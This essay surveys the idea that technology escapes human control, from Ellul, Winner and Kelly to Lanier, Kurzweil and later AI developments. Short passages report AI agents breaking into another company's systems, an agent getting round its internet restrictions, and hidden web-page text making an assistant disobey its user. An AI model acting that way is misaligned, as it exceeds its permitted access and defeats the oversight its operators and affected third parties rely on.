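The passage that troubled Joy had an older source. Kaczynski had read the French sociologist Jacques Ellul closely, and Wikiwand's *The Technological Society* quotes his brother as saying that Ellul's book of that name, written in the early 1950s, "became Ted's Bible". Ellul used "technique" to mean every method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient. EBSCO's *The Technological Society by Jacques Ellul* explains that this covers economics, politics and personal relations as well as machinery. Ellul thought technique had become autonomous and now "obeys its own laws" (quoted on a page by Aberystwyth University).

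Competition is one way this could happen. Suppose a bakery adopts a faster method that its workers hate, and can then charge less for bread. The other bakers have to copy it or close. Each of them still makes a decision, but in practice efficiency determines which method bakers use.

The fullest study of this idea is *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. He used the title phrase as a label for every claim that technology has escaped human control. He admitted that the idea was, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre", and he wanted to know why so many intelligent people believed it. He also knew that it could serve as an excuse, as it had for Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed technology for the extent of the Nazis' crimes.

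In one version of the thesis, technology has its own aims and pursues them whatever people want. In the other, technology only appears to have a will, because people have stopped making choices about it. Winner was much closer to the second. He read stories about living machines as being about human powers that people have put into their devices and no longer recognise as their own.

Winner's main example was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The creature is gentle at first. Victor Frankenstein panics when it opens its eyes, runs out of the laboratory and makes no arrangements for it, and they do not meet again for more than two years. Winner blamed the disaster on this neglect, and thought modern societies treat technology as "an unfinished creation, largely forgotten and uncared for".

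Winner also used a real case, Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps of northern Finland, who began herding reindeer with snowmobiles in the 1960s. They chose the machines because one fast roundup could replace a winter of close herding. The reindeer became wilder, and fewer calves were born, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Fuel and repairs cost money, so many families sold their animals and gave up herding. The community had been highly egalitarian but soon had clear winners and losers. Nobody had chosen this result when the Skolts adopted snowmobiles, and Winner called the process "technological drift".

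Drift causes a problem for democracy. In the usual account of American politics, people who share an interest organise to defend it. But the families who lost their herds had no reason to organise before the snowmobiles arrived, because they did not know this would happen. Winner doubted that better forecasts would be enough. In a later essay he wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk" through such changes. According to its summary, the essay criticises both the belief that technology is neutral and the belief that it determines history.

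Winner described another way people lose sight of their aims, which he called reverse adaptation. As Mars Hill Audio explains it, people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a school that sets out to educate its pupils may end up aiming for whatever its tests can measure.

Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, objected to describing technology as autonomous. Men may be captives, he wrote, "but only of other men", and talk of a Frankenstein weapons system makes it harder to do anything about the officials in charge. Winner thought such criticisms made a great deal of sense. Melman was right about weapons, because somebody signs each contract, but nobody was in charge of the Skolts' snowmobiles. The remedy is to make officials answer for their decisions, but where nobody decides, people first have to create some way of deciding together.

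### Kelly's evidence for a direction

Ten years after Joy's essay, Kelly published *What Technology Wants*, the most thorough optimistic version of the thesis. He used the word "technium" for all technology as one system, and said it leans in certain directions. He told Radiolab (2010) that he meant "want" the way a plant wants light, with no intelligence or consciousness.

His best evidence is that several people often invent the same thing independently. In the chapter *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) notes that Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876, and that historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. In a study of American patent disputes between rival inventors, both sides could prove they had a working model within a year of each other in 70 percent of cases. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany,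 the Soviet Union and the United States separately found the formula for the critical mass of a chain reaction.

Kelly also relied on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied 1,546 cases of parallel discovery. The number of discoveries made by two people, three people and so on fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly concluded that inventors are nearly interchangeable, and that if one does not make the next discovery, another will.

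But the same mathematics also gives the share of possible inventions that nobody makes. If people find each possible invention μ times on average, the share they find exactly k times is μ^k e^(−μ)/k!. The table shows the result for two averages, neither of which is Simonton's estimate.

| Number of independent inventors | Share if the average is 1 | Share if the average is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
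| One | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 18% | 22% |
| Three or more | 8% | 58% |

With an average of one, more than a third of possible inventions go unmade during the period, so they are far from inevitable. With an average of three, almost all of them are made. Kelly has a good argument for a high average, because researchers often drop a project when somebody else publishes first, and the duplicate is never recorded. Inventions missed in one period may also appear in the next.

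Still, the evidence comes from fields where many people were searching. The wartime teams found the same formula because it describes a fact of nature and because scientists had published the discovery of fission in 1939. Their work is evidence of what happens when governments pay for a search. Kelly himself reports that only two of the six teams used the formula in experiments, and only one of those built a bomb.

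Simultaneous invention is a serious objection to part of Joy's plan, because a scientist who refuses to do a piece of research will often only delay it. But simultaneous invention is little evidence of what would happen if governments stopped funding the research and made it illegal.

Kelly did not claim that every detail of a technology is fixed. He thought the electric bulb was inevitable but its shape and materials were not. On his blog, The Technium, he wrote that almost anything possible will be invented once, but few inventions come into widespread use. That leaves people a good deal of choice, since a world with one prototype of a weapon is very different from a world with thousands. In a passage from an online collection of his quotations, he writes that nobody can stop new technologies but "the character of each technology is up to us".

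He also noted that inventors who deny that inventions are inevitable still rush to file patents, as if someone else were about to have the same idea. But the rush shows only that they expect rivals. Drug companies also race each other, and a regulator can still refuse to approve the resulting drug.

### The Amish

Kelly's technium resembles Ellul's technique in that both are connected systems with their own momentum. Ellul thought the system left people less free, while Kelly thought it gave them more options. The Carnegie Council's *What Technology Wants*, a record of Kelly's October 2010 talk, introduces him as arguing that people have a moral obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world. Kelly did little to answer the earlier critics. A review, also titled *What Technology Wants*, complained of "some cursory engagement" with Winner and little mention of earlier theories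 of autonomous technology.

He paid more attention to the Amish, Christian communities in North America. In his account they are selective about machines rather than hostile to them. Some, for example, run workshop tools on compressed air but refuse to connect their houses to the electricity grid. Members try out a new device while their neighbours and bishops watch how it affects family and community life, and the community may then forbid it. This is the kind of deliberate choice that Winner found missing among the Skolts.

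Kelly admired the Amish but did not think everyone could live as they do. They buy metal, tools and medicine from the society around them, and their children normally leave school at about 14, which closes off many careers. These are real drawbacks, but the Amish show that a group can refuse cheap, useful and readily available technology for generations. They cannot protect themselves from what their neighbours build, however, and Joy worried about technologies that would harm people who had refused them.

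### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear reactor in every home, while pessimists expected apocalypse. Both groups looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops looked just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and farmers in poor countries protested against the patents.

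Brown and Duguid thought that Joy, like many forecasters, counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They also called warnings like his self-unfulfilling prophecies, because an alarm can lead people to prevent the disaster. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that self-replication was a profound challenge but said that forecasters' tunnel vision made the dangers look too large and the solutions too small.

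They were right that laws, markets and public opinion change what happens to an invention. The later history of genetically modified crops supports this. American farmers now grow modified varieties on more than 90 percent of their maize and soybean land, while farmers in the European Union grow very little.

Brown and Duguid's case against Joy is weaker. Nuclear power stations are large, expensive and visible to their neighbours, whereas Joy was writing about technologies that a few people could use without large facilities. People also turned against nuclear power partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but an accident that could spread without limit might leave no chance to learn from it. Brown and Duguid also said that Joy had thought little about how to respond to the dangers he described, which is unfair because his essay discusses treaties, inspections and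 whistle-blowers.

They also reassured readers that computers were about as far as ever from learning and using language like a five-year-old. That was reasonable in 2000, but computers now learn from examples and converse fluently, so the argument has to rest on institutions alone.

### Bans and moratoria

The record of bans is mixed, even in the cases Joy chose. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. That treaty provides no inspectors, so it was a poor model for verification. The chemical weapons treaty does provide inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, although Syria had used nerve gas after joining. Most countries have complied with both treaties, perhaps partly because these weapons have limited military use.

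Biologists have also paused some of their own work. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. The pause gave them time to decide how to do the research, which they never intended to give up.

A closer match to relinquishment began in December 2024, when 38 scientists advised in the journal *Science* against creating bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread as Joy had feared. Some of the 38 had worked towards making them. Nobody has made one, and it is too early to say whether everyone will refuse to. Refusing is also fairly easy, because no company earns money from mirror bacteria.

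### The pauses of 2026

Artificial intelligence is a harder case because companies earn billions from it. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now continue development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with the bakers, a company that stops alone may lose its business without preventing anything.

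Companies did stop some work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model on 3 September. Later that month it paused further work on its most capable models after another agent got round its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also dropped plans to release a successor in October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

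These decisions count against the claim that technology pursues its own aims, because executives stopped the machines when they wanted to. They fit Winner's version better, because OpenAI paused training after incidents while its rivals carried on. Two days after the report about the shelved model, Google announced a new one, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

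On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same. Evaluators with access to a company's secrets resemble the inspectors Joy wanted. But Amodei asked for slower development, not for giving up a field of knowledge as Joy had proposed.

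Governments have been less willing to limit AI development. Joy complained in 2000 that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). The channel that he and Xi agreed to set up is for talks about AI incidents and sets no limit on development. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that six companies had accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

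Believing that technology is autonomous can make it harder to refuse to build it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A company that thinks its rivals will build a system anyway has a reason to build it first. If every company thinks so, they all build it, and the forecast comes true because they believed it.

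In one respect AI is easier to limit than the technologies Joy described, because training the largest models takes far more than knowledge. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists the biggest site in operation at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inspectors could find such a site much more easily than a small laboratory, so governments could check compliance with an agreed limit on the largest training runs. However, a trained model is a file that people can copy easily, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download, so inspectors would have to act before or during training.

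## Jaron Lanier's objection to cybernetic totalism, and the replies

Joy feared that the enthusiasts' forecasts would come true, but later in 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the most dramatic of them would not, and that believing them was already doing harm. Lanier had coined the term "virtual reality" and founded a company to build it. He published his essay on Edge, John Brockman's website, to which many of the people he criticised regularly contributed. *Wired* ran it that December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", as quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

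### Six beliefs

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs that he thought supported one another. One concerns Moore's law, the observation that computing power for a given price doubles about every 18 months.

| Belief | Lanier's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality | Nobody can build the ideal computers of theory, and real ones break for reasons that people cannot always work out |
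| 2. People are no more than such patterns | People who believe this put up with bad software because they think it is on its way to becoming a mind |
| 3. Subjective experience does not exist or does not matter | Even an illusion is an experience |
| 4. Something like Darwin's theory is the best description of all creativity and culture | Rational thought may involve something that evolution cannot explain |
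| 5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their size and speed | Software gets slower and more bloated as hardware improves |
| 6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020 | This confuses ideal computers with real ones |

Lanier admired Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and accepted describing things as information. He objected to treating a great metaphor as the only metaphor, which he wrote separates dogmatic religion from humble science. He thought the sixth belief followed almost inevitably from the ideas of the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, although he doubted that either man accepted it. But it does not follow, because someone can think that the brain processes information and still expect that building another would take centuries, as Hillis expected of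 ordinary engineering.

Some of the people Lanier had in mind partly agreed with his criticism. Anders Sandberg, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, wrote there that such forecasts included "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff", some of it his own.

### Why software would not keep up

Thirty years of Moore's law is 20 doublings, which would make computers about a million times faster. Many of Lanier's colleagues expected that much speed to produce intelligence, but he thought software was holding hardware back. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop, which took an hour around 1990. Ten years later, on a far better machine, it ran overnight, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the computer reads it ten times as fast, the job takes ten times as long, however fast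 the processor is.

Many programs also do more than twice the work when their data doubles. A program that compares every file with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about 2 million for 2,000. A computer twice as fast would still take twice as long to do the larger job as the slower computer took to do the smaller one.

Lanier's main complaint was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a large program, and programmers keep building on old code that they are afraid to change. He saw a similar pattern in nature, where germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to become owls. He suspected that anything able to change quickly can change only within narrow limits. He therefore rejected the hope that a neural network might grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system.

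Lanier did not expect evolving programs to make software better either. More than a decade of work on evolved programs had, in his view, produced impressive isolated results but no general improvement in software. He thought evolution was good at optimising and bad at planning, and asked why it had never produced a wheel. That example is weaker than it looks, because many bacteria swim by spinning a tail with a rotary motor. But he was right about software, since evolution never became a general way of writing programs.

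### The forecast and learned systems

The year 2020 passed without the upheaval that Lanier's opponents expected, but his forecast about software has held up poorly since. A language model can handle misspellings, half-finished sentences and requests that its makers never foresaw. It can also write and correct programs, and language-model agents now revise NVIDIA's chip designs. Lanier had written that there was no evidence that people could write software that would start computers designing their successors. Engineers got much closer than he expected by training such software on human writing.

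Faster hardware also improved the quality of software, which Lanier had denied it would do by itself. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a model's prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power increased. For this one kind of software, the fifth belief was roughly correct. Lanier had qualified his claim, however, writing that Moore's law would not outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models use, is a good candidate for such an achievement.

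Lanier was right that old code persists. Linux, which he was dismayed to see still in use in 2000, runs most of the world's servers, including those that train these models. Learned systems also fail in their own ways. They state false things fluently, and a sentence hidden in a web page can make an assistant disobey its user. They usually carry on when something goes wrong, whereas a brittle program at least tends to stop.

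Lanier thought that bad software protected people. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots, and more seriously called the faults of computers the best insurance our species has. Those faults now offer less protection, because an AI agent that meets an obstacle can look for another route, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026 when it got round its internet restrictions.

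Lanier also feared that bad software would keep biotechnology so expensive that only the very rich could buy near-immortality, and that they might become almost a separate species. Software for biology has improved more than he expected. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network, predicts the shapes of proteins, and anyone has been able to look up its predictions for free since 2021. But cheap software does not guarantee cheap treatment, so his worry about inequality could prove right for other reasons.

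### What people expect of themselves

Lanier's moral argument begins with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Lanier pointed out that a computer might pass because the judge had become less intelligent. He thought people were failing small versions of the test every day. Americans, for example, borrowed money they did not need to get higher scores from credit-rating programs.

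Lanier gave a pettier example in an interview with Cave, in *Artificial Stupidity*. He wanted to abbreviate "tele-immersion" as "tele-i", but Microsoft Word kept capitalising the "i". He blamed programmers who imagined that computers were turning into creatures, and wanted them to adopt a kind of Hippocratic oath that put users first.

People do adapt to bad software, but the credit example does not depend on anyone believing that machines can think. Borrowers try to raise their scores because lenders rely on those scores, and they would do the same if a clerk added up the points on paper.

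In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) later tested whether machines pass because judges are undemanding. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, but picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time. The judges could still spot a crude machine, so GPT-4.5 passed mainly because it was better. However, the test was short, and GPT-4.5 did much worse without the instruction to play a character.

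Lanier's other moral claim is that "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." That is too strong, because a company can run a system that acts without instructions and still accept the blame for what it does. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, OpenAI had failed to steer them but was still responsible for running them.

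But he was right that the temptation exists. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and made the airline pay.

Lanier also wrote that many people in AI hoped to see software evolve and had almost stopped caring how it worked. Mitchell had objected on scientific grounds to the same attitude in Kelly's book, and Lanier added a moral objection. He thought people had embraced reason in the Enlightenment partly because they believed understanding was good in itself, and he asked whether his colleagues were ready to give that up.

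### The replies on Edge

Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists more than a dozen respondents, including the novelist Bruce Sterling, the physicists Freeman Dyson and Philip Anderson, and Stewart Brand.

George Dyson thought bad code was a good sign, because the mess of crashing programs was bringing the digital world to life. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann's paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, and argued that bad code on reliable hardware gives the same results as reliable code on bad hardware. McCarty (2000) copied this passage from Dyson to a mailing list for humanities scholars in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*.

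Von Neumann's idea works for parts that fail independently. If each of three parts is wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But three copies of the same faulty program make the same mistakes, so voting does not help, and bad code is therefore not equivalent to bad hardware. Errors in code can lead to something new when there is a way to discard the failures, as there was in Tierra. Software that tolerates errors did arrive, but it came from training neural networks, not from the accidental mess that Dyson praised.

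Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticized Lanier's view of people. According to Cave, he advised Lanier to drop the idea that people differ from machines in some fundamental way that nobody can describe. In a later book, which Kurzweil discusses in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Brooks also argued that Lanier had not shown that AI rests on an intellectual mistake. Brooks was right about this, because bad software in 2000 did not show that AI was impossible. But even if every person is a machine, it does not follow that a particular machine resembles a person, or that its owner can blame it.

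Kelly replied that imagining almost anything as computer code "will yield up new insights". Lanier could accept this, since he objected only to treating the metaphor as the whole truth. Lanier later returned to the subject in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, where he complained that people were applying the computational metaphor to everything from biology to child-rearing.

Dennett asked whether Lanier believed the cybernetic totalists' dream was impossible, or dangerous because it might succeed. He offered a reading that combined the two, in which the dream is false but people who pursue it will create something else that is evil. This fits Lanier well, since he did not expect superhuman machines but did expect people to reorganise their lives around the belief in them.

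Dennett still thought little of the essay. Jacques Du Pasquier, another member of the Extropians' list, quoted Dennett's advice to "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." In the same reply Dennett called the hope of physical immortality through cell repair a foolish fantasy, based on underestimating the complexity of life. He accepted much of the philosophy but rejected one of the grandest forecasts, which is further evidence that a person can hold some of the six beliefs without the others.

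Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay in The American Prospect, thought respondents had quibbled over practical matters and ignored Lanier's warning against any theory that claims to explain everything. This is unfair to Brooks and Dennett, who did argue about philosophy, but it describes Dyson better.

### Kurzweil and the shape of the curve

Lanier added *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) after he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. Kurzweil had shown slides of many exponential trends that all seemed to lead to one moment early in the century. Lanier argued that anyone can get such a curve by choosing the right points. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was coming to an end.

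Lanier also argued that real exponential trends run into limits. Dinosaurs grew larger for a long time, but none grew tall enough to touch the moon. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work, and that each would receive a comfortable income by post. Technology and productivity kept improving, but people went on working. Lanier's reasons included growing inequality and the public's rejection of nuclear power.

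Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, defended his curves of exponential growth in computing by arguing that cheaper and faster computing is always an advantage, whereas a larger body may or may not help an animal. He also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people who struggle with today's version of a technology to underestimate where it is heading.

One of Kurzweil's examples was the human genome. In 1985 biologists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so many of them thought a plan to finish in 15 years was absurd. But if the amount they transcribed doubled every year, they would have 1/10,000 after one year, 3/10,000 after two and 7/10,000 after three, and would finish during the fourteenth. Biologists announced a working draft in June 2000.

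The genome is a favourable example because its length was known and more of the same work would finish it. Nobody knew how much computing a thinking machine would need, or whether computing alone would be enough. Kurzweil was right to be confident about the hardware, although single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s and most later gains came from chips that do many calculations at once. Those chips turned out to suit neural networks. Lanier's distinction between quantity and quality still matters, because someone had to discover how to turn the extra computing into better software.

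Kurzweil also complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works, so AI is always "the set of problems we have not yet solved". This is a fair description of many sceptics, but it does not answer Lanier, who objects to calling even working systems AI.

Lanier's doubts about machine minds rested on a point Kurzweil accepted, that no instrument can detect whether something has experiences. Lanier imagined everyone drawing a "circle of empathy" around the things that deserve respect and rights. He left computers outside his own circle, and said that this was finally a matter of faith. Kurzweil was open to machines having experiences. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues from the same uncertainty that AI companies should start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness. Lanier would reply that people are bad at judging minds unlike their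 own, such as those of dogs. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of whether a chatbot belongs inside the circle.

### "There Is No A.I."

Lanier later extended his argument from programs to crowds. In *Digital Maoism* (2006), he wrote that people were willing to become "uncritical and dim" to make websites assembled from other people's work seem coherent. He made a similar case with the economist Glen Weyl in *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, which *It's like poetry, they rhyme* lists among their joint articles.

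In *There Is No A.I.*, which the *New Yorker* published in April 2023, Lanier applied the argument to language models. By then he worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Without denying that the models were useful, he described them as a new form of collaboration between the people whose writing and pictures were used to train them, and thought it most practical to treat them as tools, not creatures. He argued that people who regard a model as a mysterious being will operate it badly.

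Lanier proposed "data dignity", under which a system would trace an output to the people who had influenced it most, and credit or pay them. If someone asked for a film about talking cats in the style of an oil painting, certain painters, writers and actors would get a share. This would also help with safety, since tracing an answer to its sources can show why the model gave it.

The proposal would be hard to carry out. Bollen and Heylighen's small web recorded where each link's strength came from, but a language model keeps no such record, and training spreads the effect of each document over billions of weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimated which training passages most affected a model's answers and found that the influence was usually spread over many passages. Payments would then be tiny for most people, and a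 judge could rarely trace an answer to one author. Lanier is right that people made everything the model learned from, but that does not make the model any easier to explain.

Calling a model a tool also leaves out some of what models now do, such as looking for ways around a restriction. A developer can accept Lanier's moral point that people remain responsible and still need to think about a system's goals to predict its behavior.

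Lanier's *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You*, published in the *New Yorker* in March 2025, is about romantic attachment to chatbots. Lanier observed that people in his industry talk about AI as though it were a person, and about people as though they might become obsolete. His 2000 essay had mostly complained about irritating software. The newer danger is that the software pleases people, because a company can exploit users' affection far more easily than their irritation. This part of his argument has grown stronger as the technology has improved.

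### Helmreich, Hayles and Weizenbaum

Three other critics raised objections that Lanier hardly touched. Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist, spent time among the artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he argued that they had built their own culture's ideas about families, competition and creation into their programs, then treated those ideas as facts of nature when they appeared in the results. Tierra partly supports his argument, because Ray chose the scarcity and wrote the reaper. But a researcher's assumptions do not determine everything that happens afterwards. Tierra's parasites, for example, evolved without Ray writing them.

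In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), which includes her reading of Tierra, Hayles asked how people had come to think of information as separate from any material. She traced the idea to the early cyberneticists, and her main target was Moravec's proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer. Thompson's evolved circuit is a good example for her side, since the same settings behaved differently on another part of the chip. Neural networks are a harder case, because a company can copy a model's weights to thousands of machines and get nearly the same behaviour from each. This shows that some patterns can move between machines, but not that a human mind is such a pattern.

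Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, the program that Jones and Bergen's judges usually recognised as a machine. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions, and he was disturbed to find users confiding in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand some decisions, such as a judge's, to a computer even if it could make them. Unlike Lanier's case against machines, Weizenbaum's did not weaken as software improved, because it never relied on the software being bad. He had more trouble saying where to draw the line, since a program might sometimes treat people more fairly than a biased official.

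One chapter of Weizenbaum's book is about incomprehensible programs. He described large systems that many programmers had extended over the years until nobody knew all the rules the systems followed, while officials went on acting on their results. People had written every line of these programs, rather than breeding them or training them on data, but could no longer explain the whole because they had added to it faster than anyone could keep track.

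## Did the 1990s writing make opaque AI easier to accept?

Officials were already relying on incomprehensible programs when Weizenbaum wrote about them, 18 years before *Out of Control* came out, so people did not need the 1990s writers to persuade them to use machines they could not understand. The writers may still have prepared people for neural networks, which are opaque from the start. To show this, a historian would need evidence that the people who built, bought or regulated networks knew this writing, and that they would have been more reluctant without it. There is some evidence on the first point, nearly all of it about a few well-known people, and very little on the second.

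### Kelly and Hillis look back

In the 2026 version of *Still Out of Control*, published on The Technium, Kelly wrote that neural networks are "a perfect example" of everything in his book, and that the book "played a part" in getting its ideas accepted. He would now give networks several chapters, although in 1994 he mentioned them only briefly. He regrets the title, and says the book was more about "a new kind of para-control" than about losing control. This description is milder than the end of chapter 15, where he told readers to let go.

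Kelly himself gives reasons to doubt that his book helped people accept opaque AI, however well it fits the later technology. He says that it got few American reviews, that people there found technology boring, and that readers had forgotten the book by the time the Internet was growing fast. He understates its reception a little, since Fortune and the Harvard Business Review both reviewed it in 1994. Durham (1995), in *All power to the robots*, interviewed Kelly for the Times Higher Education when the British paperback came out, though he called the book a "rambling 600-page brain-dump". Managers and academics could have heard of the book, but that doesn't show that it influenced any decision about AI.

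The book sells more copies now than when it first came out. Kelly says this is because people have learned to appreciate emergence and AI. If he is right, the success of AI has made readers more receptive to the book, which is the opposite of the book making AI easier to accept.

Hillis restated his views in 2016, in *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*. The Long Now Foundation, which he and Stewart Brand helped to found, later republished it. Hillis argues that people of the Enlightenment learned to control nature by taking it apart and finding its laws, then built computers whose behaviour outgrew their understanding. He says people now have to bargain with their creations. In the design processes he admires, a person chooses among candidates or adjusts settings, and so has "input without control".

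Hillis traces this way of working partly to SNARC, a randomly wired learning machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951 and one of the first neural networks. His main examples, though, come from simulated evolution, such as walking machines bred on the Connection Machine that exploited a rounding error its programmers did not know about. He asks whether people should fear such technology or embrace it, answers "both", and adds that people remain responsible for what they make.

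Hillis's essay reached general readers quickly. The public-radio essay *Welcome to the Entanglement* (HPPR, 2016) discusses Samuel Arbesman's book about technology too complex to understand and credits Hillis with the word "Entanglement". The essayist had long suspected that nobody would understand a genuine artificial intelligence, so Hillis's word gave a name to an idea the essayist already had.

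*Wired* made the connection with neural networks explicit in the summer of 2016, when it published Jason Tanz's article "Soon We Won't Program Computers. We'll Train Them Like Dogs". Tanz explained how engineers train networks and why the results are opaque, and he quoted Hillis's essay on what was changing. Hillis, one of the 1990s enthusiasts, therefore helped present networks to the magazine's readers, 22 years after *Out of Control*. But Google was already using networks to recognise speech, and Facebook to recognise faces, so Tanz was explaining a choice that those companies had made years earlier.

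### A bestseller in China

*Out of Control* had a much bigger following in China. China Daily (2010) reported on Kelly's four-day tour when the translation came out, and described the book's theme as the power of a decentralised social system. In April 2012 he held a public conversation in Beijing with Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. They discussed how technology disrupts businesses and affects human nature, according to TechNode's *The Great Illusion* (2012). The columnist advised readers to treat Kelly's advice with some scepticism, and did not report any comments by Ma on the book.

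Wang writes in *The China Tech Canon* that Zhang Xiaolong (Allen Zhang), who created WeChat, made Kelly's book required reading and that WeChat's product managers carried it around like scripture. According to Wang, Zhang also said that a product manager who had not read it had an incomplete knowledge structure. Wang gives no source for these claims.

Zhang described his methods in London Business School's *Changemakers* and did not mention Kelly. Some of what he said fits Kelly's book about swarms. He kept his teams to about 100 people, made them independent, and gave one of them full authority to try whatever it liked. But he had also dominated every major part of the design in the early days. He still went through each detail with junior managers, did not allow a single flaw, and knew that many people thought he micromanaged. He once let a team go ahead with a plan he doubted, provided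 it took responsibility, but the team backed out. Even if Wang is right about the reading list, the book did not persuade Zhang to give up control.

WeChat also cannot settle the question, because programmers wrote it by hand. Kelly thinks his book helped Chinese entrepreneurs because they were building large systems from scratch. Neither he nor Wang claims that the book persuaded them to accept systems they could not explain.

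Wang's examples from Chinese AI companies involve other authors. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, says David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* shaped his thinking about language models. Deutsch argues that progress depends on finding good explanations, so the book would be an odd influence on someone who had given up on them. Yu Kai of Horizon Robotics repeats questions that the investor Peter Thiel made famous.

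Comparing America and China gives a rough test. Wang calls Kelly's influence in America niche, whereas in China he became a celebrity. If his book had made a large difference, Chinese companies should have taken up neural networks sooner than American ones, or with less hesitation. In December 2012 the Chinese search company Baidu bid against Google and Microsoft for a tiny firm that Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, had set up with two students. Google won, and a few weeks later Baidu announced a deep-learning institute, which Yu Kai helped to run. Companies in both countries moved within months of the same experimental result. Because the two countries differ in so many other ways, this comparison can count only against a large effect.

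### Andreessen's patron saints

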